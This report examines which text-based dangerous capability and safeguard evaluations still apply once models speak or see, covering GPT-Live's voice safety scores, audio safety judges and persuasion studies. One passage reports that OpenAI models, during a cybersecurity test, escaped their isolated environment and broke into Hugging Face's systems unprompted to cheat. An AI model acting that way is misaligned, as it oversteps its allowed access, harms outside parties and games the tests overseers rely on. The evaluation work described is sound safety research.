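# Which Dangerous Capability Evaluations Still Apply When a Model Gains Voice or Vision

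## What do dangerous capability evaluations test, and how do speaking and seeing models differ?

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into a well-defended computer network or carrying out a long plan unsupervised. Developers run them before releasing a model to help decide what protections it needs. In most of these tests, an evaluator types a question or task, the model writes an answer, and a person or program marks it. But many models now also take in speech and images, and some can speak. A modality is a kind of input or output that a model handles, such as text, speech, images, video or actions on a computer. When a model gains a new modality, some of the developer's existing results still describe the model and others no longer do. To tell which results still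 apply, one has to know what the tests measure and what happens to a request when someone speaks it or shows the model a picture.

### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm" (*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, CSIS, 2026). A model that explains uranium enrichment very well can pose little risk with a novice, who still has no centrifuges, but considerable risk with a state laboratory. A useful evaluation therefore specifies who the user is and what constraints that user faces.

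OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, contains a typical example. To test how far a model lowers the barriers to a biological weapon, evaluators ask it for sensitive information across five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Some questions concern troubleshooting failed laboratory work. Other evaluations, known as uplift studies, compare a group of people who have the model with a group who have only ordinary resources. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one, and a trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages of the work.

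Propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do, which may be far less than it can do. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* uses GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as its example. In ordinary use, the model politely declined to write harmful or discriminatory text, but people got it to do so with jailbreaks, inputs designed to get help that a model was trained to refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's models showed both the capability and the propensity to break into another company's systems. During a cybersecurity test, they got out of their isolated environment and, without being instructed to, broke into Hugging Face's systems for information that helped them cheat.

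A safeguard evaluation tests whether training and filters stop a model from giving harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the voice models that now run ChatGPT's voice mode, reports several. In one, OpenAI took recordings from users who had agreed to share them, picked cases that the previous voice model had not handled well, and scored the new model's responses. On requests about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 out of 1, against 0.74 for its predecessor. Refusing is itself a tendency, so a propensity test and a safeguard test may measure the same behaviour, but a safeguard test applies more pressure by using the requests most likely to get through.

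Capability tests and safeguard tests also differ in timing. The *Issue Brief* on evaluation types from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, places tests of maximal capability before the developer adds guardrails, and safeguard tests afterward. It recommends repeating the safeguard tests when the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), capability evaluations likewise show whether a model needs protections, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, shows whether the protections are enough.

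### Elicitation and thresholds

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it refused, misread the format or needed a tool it didn't have. Elicitation means removing the other causes, so that the score reflects the model's best performance. OpenAI tries to draw out roughly what a determined attacker could. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds, meaning the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and try again.

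The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a search for an upper bound, whereas OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. Both are right, because evaluators try to find the most a model can do but learn only that it can do at least as well as it did in the test. Someone may later find a technique that draws out more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Speech or vision may be one such technique, so a low score on a text test does not prove that the model would do as badly when given a photograph.

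Developers use capability thresholds to turn scores into decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines these as capabilities, set in advance, that call for additional safety measures once a model has them. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself once connected to equipment. Preset scores on automated tests suggest when a model may have reached a level, and experts can then investigate further. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, because of its cybersecurity skills (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, outlined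 in the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

The 2025 framework sets such thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list that April because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, so the framework has no threshold for the ability that a human-sounding voice seems most likely to change. The list may change again, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way.

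Full testing is expensive, so developers often compare models instead. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than an older model that the developer judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one is acceptable too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) treats this as an established method, provided that the prompts are consistent and that the evaluators can tell inability from refusal. Both conditions are harder to meet when one model receives the questions as text and the other as speech.

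### What happens to a request

Suppose someone at a laboratory bench says, "The culture died at the second step again. What should I change?" Their voice shakes a little, and a centrifuge hums in the background. A text test would include only the two sentences, typed. How a speaking model interprets the audio depends on how the developer built it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice, a cascaded voice system that chained three models. In this design, a speech recogniser transcribes the two sentences, a text model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The shaking voice and the centrifuge never reach the text model. *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report on the GPT-Live launch, lists tone, emotion and background noise among the things that transcription loses. Results from text evaluations come closest to applying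 in this design because the text model may be the one that evaluators tested, but they don't cover the recogniser's transcription errors.

An audio-native model takes in sound directly, without first turning it into text. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. An encoder converts the recording into numbers that represent its sounds, a projector converts those numbers into a form that a language model can use, and the language model produces a reply. If the model also speaks, further components turn its output back into sound. This process sometimes preserves paralinguistic cues, the information in how someone speaks, such as tone, age, accent or emotion. According to Luo and colleagues, designs that compress sound into a fixed set of units risk discarding cues that matter for safety. Designs that keep a continuous signal preserve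 more of the voice but also give attackers more to manipulate. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the predecessor of GPT-Live, handled sound within a single model but took turns, waiting for silence before it answered and sometimes mistaking a pause for the end of a sentence.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It also delegates hard work to a separate, stronger model while it keeps talking. With the laboratory request, GPT-Live might say "mhmm" while the speaker hesitates and then pass the problem to GPT-5.5, the stronger model at launch. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that the two models share the context of the conversation but run separately. GPT-5.5 works out an answer and GPT-Live speaks it. Meanwhile,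 automatic checks monitor both sides of the conversation and can steer the reply, interrupt it or end the call.

GPT-Live has close rivals. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9, GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra behind it at 83.2, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live at 82.6 (Riley, 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...*).

A vision-language model is laid out much like an audio-native one. If the person at the bench photographs the dish and types the question, an image encoder divides the photograph into small patches and turns each into numbers. An adapter converts these into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model processes the picture and the question together and writes an answer. The photograph may show things that the question doesn't mention, such as a discoloured patch or a label at the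 edge of the frame. Some systems combine all of these channels. According to 吕, Google's Gemini Live in mid-2026 handled audio, video, images and text with a single set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

### Five conditions for carrying a text result over

A text result carries over to a speaking or seeing model only if all of the following hold:

1. The model receives the same information as it did in the text test.
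2. Its ability to do the task is the same.
3. Its safeguards respond in the same way.
4. Its output affects people, or the world, in the same way.
5. The scorer sees everything that matters.

A developer might want to apply GPT-5.5's text results on laboratory troubleshooting to GPT-Live and the request from the bench, in a case where the culture is of a dangerous microbe.

GPT-Live receives the person's words, the tremor in their voice and the sound of the centrifuge. GPT-5.5 receives only what the system passes on, which may be much less. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) includes sample code for outside developers in which the application inserts the conversation's context into a written instruction and asks for a reply in "two short spoken sentences". In that arrangement, GPT-5.5 learns of the tremor only if it has been described in words.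 For a troubleshooting question, little is lost, because the words describe nearly all of the problem. A misheard quantity would do more damage. If the person also sends a photograph of the dish, the model has different information from what the text evaluation provided, and the text score could be too low.

Whether the ability is the same depends on which model does the reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 with its strongest delegation setting scored 84.2%, and Advanced Voice Mode, which could not delegate, scored 45.3%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in more than delegation, but *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* also finds the biggest gains on the tasks that went to GPT-5.5. If GPT-Live answers the bench question by itself, GPT-5.5's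 text score probably overstates the danger. Overstating the danger is safer than understating it, and OpenAI based its risk decision on GPT-Live partly on the voice model's weakness without delegation. Outside developers can also choose which model handles the delegated tasks, so replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra changes the system's dangerous capabilities while the voice stays the same.

GPT-Live may refuse a request before delegating it, GPT-5.5 may refuse it afterwards, and the automatic checks may cut the answer off. OpenAI states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, which is a reason to expect GPT-5.5's refusals to carry over to voice. That statement does not cover requests that GPT-Live answers alone. There is no standard correction for voice, because results differ between voice systems. On synthetic spoken prompts about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1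 scored 0.97 and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.63. Refusals also affect capability tests, because an evaluator who mistakes a spoken refusal for ignorance will underestimate the model's capabilities.

Whether an answer is written or spoken may also affect how useful it is to a person at the bench. They can keep a written protocol, search it and check each step against it. A short spoken answer is easier to forget, but they can listen while their hands are busy and ask a follow-up question in a second. It's hard to say in advance which difference would matter more. An uplift study with people at a bench could settle this, but a score for the written answer doesn't.

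Finally, the scorer needs access to whatever made the answer helpful or harmful. In its tests on real users' recordings, OpenAI transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. A transcript is nearly enough for scoring laboratory advice, but the scorer also needs a record of whether GPT-Live delegated the question. Without that record, the result will reflect an unknown mixture of two models. A transcript would be far less adequate if the caller asked GPT-Live to play a worried bank employee and keep a frightened customer on the line, because much of the harm could come from tone and timing, which a transcript leaves out.

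## How are text tests turned into spoken ones, and what is lost?

The cheapest way to test a speaking model is to convert a developer's existing written tests to audio with text-to-speech. This keeps the wording, so the written and spoken scores are at least based on the same questions. But some written tests depend on layout and symbols that can't be read aloud. Synthetic speech also normally lacks the hesitation, mumbling and background television noise of real calls.

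### Reading written tests aloud

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early version of the method. OpenAI turned questions from existing datasets into audio with its own synthesiser, Voice Engine, and played them to GPT-4o. OpenAI scored only the words of each answer, as text, unless the test concerned the sound itself, such as whether the model would copy someone's voice. This let OpenAI reuse its existing questions and scoring tools.

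Some questions don't convert well to speech, and OpenAI's examples are equations, code, and text that relies on spacing or symbols. It either left such tasks out or rewrote them first, reasoning that people are unlikely to say such things to a voice assistant. That reasoning is fair for ordinary use but less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants help with an attack may be willing to read out an awkward string of characters. Excluding code also means that a cybersecurity test misses most of the field.

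Voice models can mishear letters and numbers even in questions that can be read aloud. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1.1 recognises them more reliably than its predecessor (凤凰网, *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型*, 2026). If so, the new model could do better on a spoken chemistry question full of quantities without knowing any more chemistry.

OpenAI acknowledges that a mistake in a converted test may come from the speech synthesiser rather than the model. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right in writing, and the conversion garbles one question in ten so badly that the model can only guess. Its spoken score will be about 75% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 25), although its knowledge is unchanged. Such errors tend to make a model look safer than it is, because a garbled question makes it look less able and a garbled harmful request may draw a harmless answer that counts as safe. Evaluators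 can catch many of these errors by running the synthetic audio through a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the original text. They can also give the same model the same questions in writing, which shows how much the change of format affects its score.

Results could also depend on whose voice reads the test. OpenAI compared its three official system voices with voices based on 27 English samples from men and women in a wide range of countries. GPT-4o did marginally, but not significantly, worse with the more varied voices on four tests of knowledge and common sense, and its refusals did not vary with the voice. One of the four tests was a selection from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, that included virology and computer security but left out subjects heavy in mathematical or scientific notation.

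This is decent evidence that accent made little difference to GPT-4o on short questions in English. It is much weaker evidence about real callers, because Voice Engine generated all of the speech. OpenAI says such a test may miss intonation, emotional tone, background noise and people talking over one another. Converting the request from the laboratory bench this way would produce the same two sentences in a steady voice, without the noise of the centrifuge.

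Scoring the answer as text also loses information. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice, which a transcript would not show. OpenAI therefore built a separate classifier that checks the audio output and blocks any voice other than the approved one.

OpenAI used converted tests mainly for general knowledge and for safety behaviour such as refusing. It also ran a persuasion study with voice, but most of its evaluations for severe risks covered only text and vision. Other developers' spoken tests also cover safeguards. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, has released spoken versions of adversarial prompts in 23 categories of harmful content. Ivry and Watanabe note in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that these still mostly consist of one prompt and one response. Neither company's tests show much about whether a model could guide someone through a dangerous procedure by voice.

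### GPT-Live's two test sets

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two sets of what it calls voice-native evaluations. One uses recordings of real users. For the other, OpenAI generates prompts from its safety policies, targeting difficult or rare cases, and converts them to speech. Both sets test safeguards, and the system card reports no spoken test of dangerous capabilities.

Each table cell gives the score of the older Advanced Voice Mode model, followed by the score of the GPT-Live model that replaced it. A higher score is safer, and the mini models are the smaller versions.

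| Category | Real prompts, full model | Real prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, full model | Synthetic prompts, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
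| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

These scores describe the July models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1.

Six categories appear in both the synthetic and the real prompt sets, giving twelve comparisons across the two model sizes. The new model improved more on the synthetic prompts in eleven of them and equally on both in the twelfth, illicit behaviour for the mini model. This is partly because the old models mostly did worse on the synthetic prompts and so had more room to improve. The prompts also differ in kind. OpenAI describes the synthetic ones as clear, intentionally constructed risks, whereas real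 conversations are often ambiguous, run longer and include repeated attempts to steer the model. It warns that strong results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real conversations.

OpenAI chose real prompts that the old models had handled poorly, which biases the comparison in favour of the new models. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the old models will have failed some of these prompts by chance. Even if two models were equally safe, the one whose failures were used to choose the prompts would tend to score lower. The rise from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour therefore probably overstates the improvement. The 0.97 is more informative than the rise, because it shows that GPT-Live-1 handled nearly all of a difficult set. Neither score measures how often the models give unsafe answers in everyday use, as OpenAI also points out.

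OpenAI lists the transcription of the real recordings before the model's response, so it is also unclear what the model heard. OpenAI may have played GPT-Live-1 the recordings and used the transcripts only for grading, in which case the scores reflect real voices, including any fear or drunkenness in them. It may have given the model the transcripts, which would make this a text test with unusually natural wording. Or it may have used a synthesiser to read the transcripts aloud, which would fit with its removal of identifying details, since a voice can identify its owner. The name "voice-native" suggests that the model heard the recordings, but does not confirm it. OpenAI does state that it used the synthetic prompts as audio inputs. If the model never heard the original recordings, however, neither set tested it on a real human voice.

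OpenAI's red teamers covered some of what the sets may miss, including childlike voices and deliberately altered audio. They worked with the system-level safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes, but it publishes no scores for this work, so outsiders cannot compare it with the results in the table.

### How much does the fall in emotional reliance mean?

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor with real prompts (0.82, down from 0.88) but much higher with synthetic ones (0.91, up from 0.72). In an addendum to the system card for its text model GPT-5, OpenAI describes a test of the same name, in which another language model checks whether a response breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The GPT-Live card doesn't explain how its test is scored, but if it works the same way, 0.82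 means that 18% of responses to real prompts failed.

OpenAI calls the fall statistically insignificant without giving the number of prompts. One can estimate how many prompts would have made it significant. Assume that each model answered the same number of prompts, *n*, once each, that every answer simply passed or failed, that the prompts were independent of one another, and that OpenAI used the usual 5% significance level with a two-sided test. If the test also treats the two models' results as separate samples, the fall becomes significant at about

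n ≈ 1.96² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.06² ≈ 270 prompts per model.

The scores are rounded, so the true fall could be anywhere from five to seven points. Detecting a five-point fall would take about 390 prompts, and a seven-point fall about 200. If both models received the same prompts, a paired test would be better, since it counts only the prompts on which their results differ. If GPT-Live-1 failed and the old model passed on 9% of the prompts, and the reverse happened on 3%, about 130 prompts would be enough.

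So the category probably contained a few hundred prompts at most, and perhaps far fewer. With 100 prompts per model, the old model would have failed 12 and the new one 18. The 95% confidence interval for the change in pass rate would run from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4, so the new model could be much worse or slightly better. "Not statistically significant" here means that the test was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point fall, OpenAI would need about 550 prompts per model, on the same assumptions as the first estimate.

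The fall may be more serious than the significance test suggests, because GPT-Live-1 scored lower even though the choice of prompts favoured it. But the real-prompt set yields twelve comparisons between old and new models, and a couple of small declines among twelve would be unsurprising even if nothing had got worse. The other decline, on sexual content for the mini model, was only two points.

The evidence that the two sets disagree is stronger than the evidence for the fall itself. GPT-Live-1 lost 6 points on real prompts and gained 19 on synthetic ones, a difference of 25 points. Under the same assumptions, and treating the two sets as independent, that difference would be significant with about 33 prompts per model in each set. The mini model shows a similar pattern, with no change on real prompts and a gain of 17 points on synthetic ones. The sets also disagree on mental health, where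 GPT-Live-1 stayed at 0.90 on real prompts but rose from 0.57 to 0.84 on synthetic ones.

A likely explanation is that emotional dependence builds up over one or more conversations, and a prompt written from a policy can only describe it. A caller who says "you're the only one I can talk to" gives the model a much clearer cue than one who has chatted pleasantly for forty minutes and keeps finding reasons not to hang up. OpenAI's account of the two sets fits this explanation, but it hasn't published the prompts that would settle the matter. Until it does, the real prompts deserve more weight for this category, and the gain on the synthetic prompts is poor evidence that GPT-Live-1 handles dependence better than its predecessor.

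### Does it matter whether the judge hears the audio?

Developers usually use another model to judge whether a speaking model's answer was safe. The judge can read a transcript, listen to the recording or do both. Ivry and Watanabe tested how much this choice matters. They started with 100 harmless spoken dialogues of three to ten turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories such as deception, violence and self-harm, and at five levels of severity. A synthesiser then spoke the new turn in a voice modelled on the original speaker's. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with a single unsafe turn. In a check on 160 dialogues, human raters recognised 97% of the unsafe ones but also marked 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

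The judges gave each dialogue a safety score between 0 and 1. Ivry and Watanabe measured a judge's sensitivity as the average drop in score from the harmless originals, at the severity level where that drop was smallest. They also measured how often a judge put the severity levels in the right order.

The most sensitive judge was LLaMA, a text-only model, which reached a sensitivity of 0.457 with a perfect transcript. Of the three audio models in the main comparison, Audio Flamingo 3 scored highest, at 0.280 with a perfect transcript, but it scored only 0.154 with sound alone. MERaLiON, by contrast, was most sensitive with sound alone. Adding sound to the transcript barely changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity but improved its ordering of severity from 0.667 to 0.800.

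But perfect transcripts exist only when the evaluator wrote the script. When Ivry and Watanabe replaced them with the output of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, LLaMA's sensitivity fell from 0.457 to 0.282, even though Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe argue that the unsafe meaning often depends on a few words, so a small error in one of them removes the evidence. A smaller version of Whisper, with more than twice the error rate, gave almost the same sensitivity (0.288). The overall error rate is a poor guide to whether a transcript is good enough for judging safety, so evaluators would do better to check whether the words that make the content unsafe were transcribed correctly.

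Sound helped more in some categories than in others. Across the models, judges with both the recording and the transcript ranked the severity of deceptive content correctly about 76% of the time, against 61% for those with only the transcript, and for hateful content the figures were 71% and 54%. Ivry and Watanabe then tested whether the judges were responding to tone or just recovering words that the transcript had missed. They reversed the sound in 160-millisecond slices, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves the rhythm and loudness. Some of the effects of tone on the scores persisted, so the judges did respond to the way people spoke, but the response varied between models and did not always improve the judgment.

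Other choices had effects at least as large. Changing the judge's written instructions shifted sensitivity by as much as 0.4. LLaMA's sensitivity also depended heavily on whether the unsafe turn came at the start or the end of a dialogue, which is a problem for anyone scoring long calls. The synthesiser had a small effect too, as safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 when Ivry and Watanabe regenerated a harmless turn with the same words. The original dialogues were already synthetic, so this compares two synthetic versions and does not show how far either is from a human voice.

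A developer that compares a new voice model with an old one should therefore use the same judge, instructions and source of transcripts for both. Otherwise, a change in the scoring could be mistaken for a change in safety. Having people listen to a sample of the recordings also helps, particularly for deception, where the transcript-only judges did noticeably worse.

The benchmark probably understates how much a judge gains from hearing the audio. GPT-4o wrote the unsafe turns as text, so nearly all of the harm is in the words, where a text judge can find it. The benchmark was not designed to include dialogues in which every sentence is innocent and only the delivery is menacing, which would be much harder for LLaMA to judge.

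## Do persuasion results from text chats hold when the model speaks?

Speaking could change a model's score on a persuasion test even if its words stay the same, because the score is the change in someone's opinion, and people may react to a voice as well as to an argument. By contrast, a correct answer to a chemistry question is still correct when read aloud. Large experiments have shown that models can shift political opinions in text chats, and do so better than expert human persuaders. The evidence on speaking models is much more limited, but it suggests that they also persuade people, and that their lead over human persuaders may shrink or disappear when both speak.

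### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns each person to a conversation with a model that argues for one side or to a control group that gets no such argument. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose both groups average 40 at first, and afterwards the group that talked with the model averages 52 and the control group 42. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 10 points. The control group's two-point rise shows how much ratings would have changed without the model's argument, perhaps because people thought harder about the question the second time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the most likely cause of any large difference between them.

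Researchers choose different control groups, which makes their results hard to compare exactly. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched a video unrelated to politics or looked at a blank page. In other experiments, control participants chatted with a model about something harmless or recorded their own views on the topic.

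The *Benchmarking* experiment also showed some people a short video of a human advocate, while others exchanged messages with a chatbot. The speaker, the length and the chance to reply differed between the two groups, so comparing them doesn't show whether video is more persuasive than text. To isolate the effect of a voice, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear or read the same model arguing the same case.

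### What the text experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed political issues in writing with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect across the versions tested was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it wrote, and at least a third of their effect remained a month later.

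The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, but the claims did not have to be true. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

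*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) similarly found that, in written conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, models mainly used facts and evidence and shifted people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements typically do. This matters for speech because presenting facts takes words, and a model can use fewer words when it speaks.

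In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared frontier models with people who could be expected to be persuasive. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held some 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a control group, and how much further AI moved them.

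| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 of the debaters back and let them practise against the AI, study how their past conversations had gone and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, though the change was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

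The AI only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and made each one take about 92 seconds. This roughly matched the debaters, who had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under them, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. These results fit the explanation that AI wins by delivering more information. But the researchers shortened and delayed the replies at the same time, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the loss came from the delay.

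### How much does speaking slow a model down?

Speech seems to impose a similar limit. Someone can skim a 294-word message in well under a minute, but saying it aloud at an ordinary pace takes about two minutes. If AI's advantage depends on the volume of information, a speaking model should lose some of that advantage. How much it loses depends on how tight the limit is. Comparing ten minutes of chat with ten minutes of talk can show this roughly.

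In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI averaged 6.5 replies and about 1,900 words per conversation. The slowed-down AI averaged 6.4 replies and about 350 words. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes, so the unrestricted AI produced about 1,400 words every ten minutes and the slowed-down AI about 250.

The best figures for speech come from *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), in which people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o. Together, the person and the model spoke an average of 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes. If the model did between half and two-thirds of the talking, it spoke about 630 to 840 words in ten minutes.

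| Conversation | Model's words in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Text, unrestricted | about 1,400 |
| Speech | about 630 to 840 |
| Text, held to the debaters' speed and length | about 250 |

These are rough estimates. The 14 minutes include conversations with slow human typists, so the unrestricted AI probably wrote more per minute than the table shows. Frantzi and colleagues also capped each spoken reply at roughly 90 words, and the model could have said more without that cap.

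Even so, speech limits the model much less than the restriction that produced the tie. Talking cuts the model's output roughly in half, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues cut it by more than 80%. A speaking model also doesn't make its listener wait a minute and a half for each answer.

One can turn this into a rough forecast. In the 2026 experiments, cutting the claims from 37 to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. Suppose the whole loss came from the missing claims, and that each halving of their number costs the same amount. One halving then costs

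4.2 × ln 2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points.

If a model makes claims in proportion to its words, speaking would reduce its persuasive effect by about two to three points. The unrestricted AI's effect was about 14 points, so most of it would remain. The true loss may well be smaller, because the slowed-down AI made one claim for every 29 words instead of one for every 52. A speaking model could do the same, although listeners may struggle to follow speech that dense.

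The finding that AI beats experts is much less likely to carry over to speech than the finding that AI changes minds, because speech frees the humans from typing. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds come to about 34 words a minute, and most people can talk several times as fast. A spoken debate would therefore slow the AI down and speed its opponents up. Canvassers might gain the most, since their job is to talk to people and the experiment made them type.

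The limit may also matter less when the aim is to make someone act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that measured behaviour as well as attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues say it shows that effects on the two can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at moving people to political action. In their own test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had a written conversation with AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had one with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, which may take only a few well-chosen facts. If so, a model could make the same appeal by voice with little loss.

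### Why a voice might persuade more

Speech delivers words more slowly than text, but it also carries warmth and emphasis, and it may make the speaker seem more thoughtful or trustworthy. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing its voice mode, some outside testers worried that false information would be more persuasive when spoken, especially if someone told the model to sound emotional. OpenAI also warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust the model more than they should.

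Speech might also persuade more than text because people take in more of it. Someone reading 294 words on a screen may skip everything after the first two sentences and miss the model's extra claims. A listener can't skim, and can't easily go back to check a doubtful figure. But a listener can stop paying attention, and someone who is cooking or driving may take in very little.

Interruption also changes the conversation. The spoken conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' trial averaged about 16 turns, against 6.5 in the written ones with unrestricted AI, although the two teams may have counted turns differently. When a person objects halfway through a sentence, the model can drop the failed argument straight away and try another. In text, it might have written 200 words on the wrong point. In the 2025 experiments, conversation worked better than a fixed message, which suggests that such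 responsiveness helps. But the fixed message was only 200 words long, so the conversations probably also contained more information, which could explain some of the advantage.

The best evidence on warmth comes from persuasion by humans, and it suggests modest effects. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg et al., 2021), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. If seeing a face and hearing a voice were powerful in themselves, one would expect a larger gap. But the videos couldn't answer back, and a voice might matter more in a conversation, where people can build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Santoro and colleagues (2025), in which listening attentively and without judgment did not make people more persuasive over video.

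Neither result rules out a large effect from an AI voice. A model can keep up a patient, friendly tone for hours, and a developer can test hundreds of voices to find the most persuasive one. But the fact that people find voices pleasant is not enough evidence to expect that adding a voice would make a model much more persuasive.

### What the voice experiments found

In 2024, OpenAI compared how much GPT-4o's voice and human voices changed the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Some listened to a recorded clip made by either GPT-4o or a person, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, GPT-4o's effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for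 clips.

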